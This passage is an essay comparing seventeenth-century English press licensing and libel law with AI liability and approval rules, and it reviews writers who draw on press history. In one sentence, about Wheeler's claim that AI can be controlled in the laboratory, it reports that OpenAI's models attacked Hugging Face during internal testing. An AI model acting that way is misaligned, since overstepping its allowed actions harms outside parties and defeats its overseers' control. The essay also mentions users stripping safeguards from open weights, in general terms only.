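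Unlike a government prosecuting a critic, a haulage company suing a developer over a corrupted database has no power over the developer except what a court gives it. The company is also not trying to silence criticism, so Madison's complaint that a government could use penalties to protect itself at election time hardly applies to its claim.

The two systems are also likely to make opposite mistakes. Ministers wanted to silence their critics, which gave them a reason to prosecute writing that did no harm. People harmed by AI, however, will often have too little reason to sue, so the larger worry with AI liability is uncompensated harm rather than excessive punishment.

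The contrast is only partial, since libel law protected private people as well as ministers. Some AI laws, such as Minnesota's nudification law, also provide for penalties on top of compensation for victims. A government could pressure a company whose model embarrassed it by enforcing such a law selectively.

### What counted as harm?

Under Holt's test in Tutchin's case, words were criminal if they tended to give people a bad opinion of the government. Nobody had to show that a reader had acted on them, and the court had no way to measure how far the public's opinion of Queen Anne's ministers had fallen. The haulier, by contrast, has to prove that its data was corrupted and what the repairs cost, and a court can check both.

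That improvement removes much of what made seditious libel objectionable, but only as long as AI liability is limited to damage of this kind. People also complain that models give biased or misleading answers, and a law that made companies liable for those would bring back many of the old difficulties about truth and opinion.

Weil's punitive damages would raise a different difficulty, because a jury would have to judge what harm a model might have caused. That is closer to Holt's test than calculating the cost of actual damage is.

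Some seventeenth-century writers thought print was physically dangerous. In *The Original and Growth of Printing* (1664), Richard Atkyns, who held a royal patent for printing law books, conceded to the king that words were too weak to kill a man, but said they could "direct how, and when, and what Men shall be killed". A model that gives working instructions for a weapon fits that description better than most pamphlets did.

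### Who could be found and made to pay?

A printer was fairly easy to find because he needed a heavy press, type, paper and workmen. The workmen could also testify against him, as they did against John Matthews. Authors were harder to trace, so Locke wanted a named printer or bookseller to answer for each book.

People got round these controls. Kitchin's 1913 biography, *Sir Roger L'Estrange*, describes a Presbyterian petition of 1661 that came out with no printer's name. When the friends of an imprisoned minister, Zachary Crofton, suppressed a printed pamphlet in his defence, handwritten copies circulated instead. Copying by hand was slow, so a writer who avoided the press gave up most of his readers. Someone who runs downloaded model weights on a private computer can escape the developer's supervision while giving up much less.

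A large AI developer is easier to find than any seventeenth-century printer and can pay far more. In these respects AI liability should work better than libel law did, as long as the company runs the model itself and can pay for the damage. But a printer risked prison, the pillory and occasionally his life, while a company's shareholders ordinarily risk only their investment. The comparison fails when an unknown user causes harm with an open model, or when the potential harm is so large that liability would not deter even a rich developer.

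### Is a model more like a book or a press?

Seventeenth-century officials dealt with finished texts, whereas an AI model produces new text for each user, and an agent can also take actions. In this respect, a model is more like the printing press than a printed text. Whether anyone can withdraw a model depends on how its developer releases it.

| | Printed pamphlet | Hosted model | Published weights |
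|---|---|---|---|
| How fast it spreads | Over days or weeks, as carriers take copies out of London | At once, to every customer | As fast as people can download the files |
| What the holder can do | Read it, lend it, or reprint it with a press | Ask for whatever the developer allows | Run it, copy it, and try to strip out its safeguards |
| Who can stop further use | Messengers, for copies still in the shop | The developer | Nobody, reliably |
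| What remains after a recall | Copies in private hands, and what readers remember | Whatever users have already made or done | Every copy that users downloaded |

Liability after release suits a hosted model better than it suited the books Blackstone had in mind, because a hosted model is easier to recall than a pamphlet. It suits published weights less well than it suited those books, because anyone with a copy of the weights can make more, while a reader who wanted more copies of a pamphlet needed a printer.

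If a model is like a press, opponents of prior approval can still cite 1695, because the 1662 Act restricted presses as well as books and Parliament gave up both controls. But presses spread slowly. *The AI Attenuation Problem* (Newman, 2025) gives figures of only five printers in London in 1500 and at least 33 printers and booksellers by 1523. People also had to build each new press and set the type for every page by hand. Unlike a press, an AI agent can do harm that neither its developer nor its user chose.

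### Did people in the 1660s think print could cause a catastrophe?

Many royalists thought it already had. In 1663 Roger L'Estrange argued for stricter control of printing in his pamphlet *Considerations and proposals in order to the regulation of the press*. Its full title promised examples of treasonous and seditious pamphlets "proving the necessity thereof". He wrote elsewhere that freedom of the press and the pulpit was enough to "embroyl the best ordered Government in the world".

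L'Estrange also worried about how fast copies spread and how many there were. In his attack on the 1661 petition, he complained that the petitioners had hidden it from the bishops they addressed, while copies "flie in swarms about the nation". He thought unlicensed printing had already damaged the restored monarchy by turning people who had welcomed the king in 1660 towards the Presbyterians. Kitchin writes that such petitions reminded royalists like L'Estrange of those that had come before the civil war.

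Parliament had taken a similar view. The preamble to the *Sedition Act 1661* states that the recent troubles came "in a very great measure" from seditious sermons, pamphlets and speeches, and that later generations might relapse without a remedy. The preamble puts even more weight on the mistaken belief that Parliament could make law without the king. Atkyns went further and called press freedom the main cause of Charles I's imprisonment. He wrote that ordinary people believed even a ballad because it was in print, and that Parliament controlled the presses so completely that the king could not be heard.

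People who feared an unlicensed press were worried about another civil war. Historians estimate that fighting and disease killed close to 200,000 people in England during the last one, which ended with the king's execution. Anyone over sixty in 1695 could remember it. The members of Parliament who let licensing lapse that year were therefore taking a risk that many of their contemporaries would have called catastrophic. This makes 1695 a better precedent for AI than it would be if people had feared only minor harms.

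The timing gives the fear some support. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, pamphlets multiplied, and the civil war began the next year. But the Star Chamber's decree of 1637 was one of the strictest press laws England ever had, and it did not prevent the crisis. The quarrel between king and Parliament both ended the censorship and started the war, so the order of events cannot show that the end of censorship caused the war.

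Licensing did not save the governments that followed either. Parliament appointed its own licensers in 1643 and replaced them more than once. Kitchin describes the twenty years before 1660 as a time of greater severity towards the press rather than liberty. Goff, writing for Gale, notes that under Cromwell only two newspapers continued to appear with a licence, and the republic still collapsed soon after his death.

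Some of those who blamed the press also had something to gain. Atkyns had spent 23 years and more than £1,000 in the courts defending royal control over law printing. In November 1660 a group of printers asked the king for a company of their own, free of the booksellers. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, they called it the only way to prevent books that had "fomented the late troubles". L'Estrange, who had written seditious pamphlets against the Commonwealth, became Surveyor of the Press the same year he published his proposals.

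AI companies that warn of catastrophe and then propose rules they can easily meet invite the same suspicion. That is a good reason to read their proposals carefully, but the companies can still be right about the danger even if they benefit from warning about it.

### What did the years after 1695 show?

The press grew enormously without causing the disaster L'Estrange expected. The number of newspapers printed each year in England rose from under a million in 1690 to fourteen million in 1780, according to History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century*. The population grew much more slowly. England had no further civil war on the scale of the 1640s. In 1704, Defoe, who had stood in the pillory for a pamphlet the year before, observed in *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* that it was much easier to call the licentiousness of the press a public grievance than to prove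 it.

But the period also saw Jacobite risings in 1715 and 1745, and contemporaries said that Tory newspapers kept up the Jacobites' spirits and inflamed the mob. The historian Kathleen Wilson, quoted in an essay published by Gale, points out that those papers also reported the government's campaign against the Jacobites and the feeble Tory response. Those reports might have discouraged readers. It is hard to say whether the newspapers made the risings more or less likely.

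After licensing ended, the government prosecuted publishers, taxed newspapers and kept its licenser for the theatre. Frequent elections also gave its opponents a way to challenge it without fighting. The country may have avoided another civil war because L'Estrange had exaggerated the danger, or because the remaining controls and the new political system contained it, and the record fits both explanations.

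It also says little about small risks. Suppose that ending licensing had created a fixed chance of a new civil war each year:

| Yearly chance of a civil war | Chance of 50 years without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | About 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 99.5% |

Fifty years without a civil war would be strong evidence against an annual risk of 1 in 10, but only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 100. L'Estrange wrote as if disorder were close to certain, so the record counts heavily against his view. Many people who want AI models to require approval are worried about a less likely harm, one so large that even a tiny chance of it matters. No plausible number of years without such a harm could settle whether they are right.

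The evidence from print is also hard to apply to AI because AI could do serious harm without persuading many people. A pamphlet could help start a war only by persuading a great many people, most of whom had time to hear an answer and could refuse to fight. A model that helps to make a pathogen has to help only one person who already wants to use it, and a published reply would not protect the victims.

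England's experience after 1695 is useful evidence about the risk that AI models will spread dangerous political opinions. The end of licensing came close to testing that risk, and the results favour leaving people free to publish. The same experience provides almost no evidence about the risk of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, because print never posed a comparable danger.

### What have other writers concluded from press history?

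Three writers have drawn on the history of the press to discuss AI, but none of them sets out to test whether the threat of punishment after 1695 prevented harm.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, comes closest to using the history as reassurance. His *History's message about regulating AI* (Brookings, 2019) recounts fears about the press, the railway and the telegraph that now seem comic. A sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon, for example, told his congregation that "we must root out printing or printing will root us out". The paper advises governments to regulate a technology's effects instead of the technology itself.

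The vicar's warning had some basis, since Wheeler's own later article lists the Reformation among the effects of printing, and the Catholic clergy lost their place in England because of it. The 2019 list also contains only warnings that now look foolish. A list of products that people should have feared sooner would include Elixir Sulfanilamide. Wheeler's reassurance rested partly on the view that research into human-like AI was moving slowly, which now looks mistaken.

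Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) takes the danger more seriously. Wheeler compares Gutenberg's press to open-source software because other people could copy and improve the design, and nobody could control it once it had spread. He thinks the same is true of AI, since one software platform has more than 8,000 open-source generative models. He wants transparency, audits and new expert agencies to oversee AI's effects.

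Wheeler's historical example is Pope Leo X, who could not control the presses and so in 1515 forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval. Wheeler calls this ham-handed but sees it as an early attempt to regulate effects. The Pope's rule was also a form of licensing. Wheeler's distinction concerns what a government regulates, not whether it acts before or after release, so people who disagree about requiring approval before release could all accept it. He also wrote that AI can be controlled in the laboratory, but two years later OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

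In *Understanding technology regulation through history*, Ali Ekber Cinar (2025), a doctoral candidate in law at McGill University, focuses on who wrote the rules for printing in England, from its arrival in the 1470s to the Copyright Act of 1710. He finds that the authorities supported the press until it threatened their interests. They then allied themselves with the Stationers' Company, and only outside upheavals broke the alliance. Economic power mattered most to the outcome. He concludes that people without money or a direct stake in printing had little influence, and that a wider range of interests was needed to prevent monopoly and censorship.

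This is a sensible warning about the White House's secret review framework, which the large AI companies saw before most developers of open models did. But the warning doesn't favour liability over approval, because a rich company can lobby for a limit on damages as easily as for a licensing rule that keeps out its rivals. Most of the period Cinar studies also falls before 1695, so his evidence is mainly about how licensing and monopoly worked together.

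Cinar draws the parallel cautiously, offering no prescriptions and writing that AI operates at "a scale, speed and complexity with no direct historical parallel". He is bolder in McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI regulation* (2025), where he says that many of the same issues are repeating today. He means the concentration of power and the need for balanced regulation, and the resemblance is fairly strong on both.

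Newman, then a law student at Texas A&M, starts from Justice Barrett's question whether an editorial decision is still protected speech when a company leaves it to an AI system. She argues that the problem is older than it looks. The press separated the author of an idea from the person who copied and spread it, and the English authorities responded by requiring both names on the work. She traces the problem back further, to the time before a statute of 1275, when someone accused of spreading a libel could defend himself by saying he had not invented the rumour.

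Newman acknowledges that only people started rumours and passed them on. This limits the analogy, because an AI system may produce a sentence that no person thought of, and then there is no author to name. Her comparison also concerns whether the Constitution protects a decision, and she applies it to state laws that restrict what social media companies may remove. It leaves open who should pay when a model causes damage.

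In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) now draws his lessons from a more recent precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and warns that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today".
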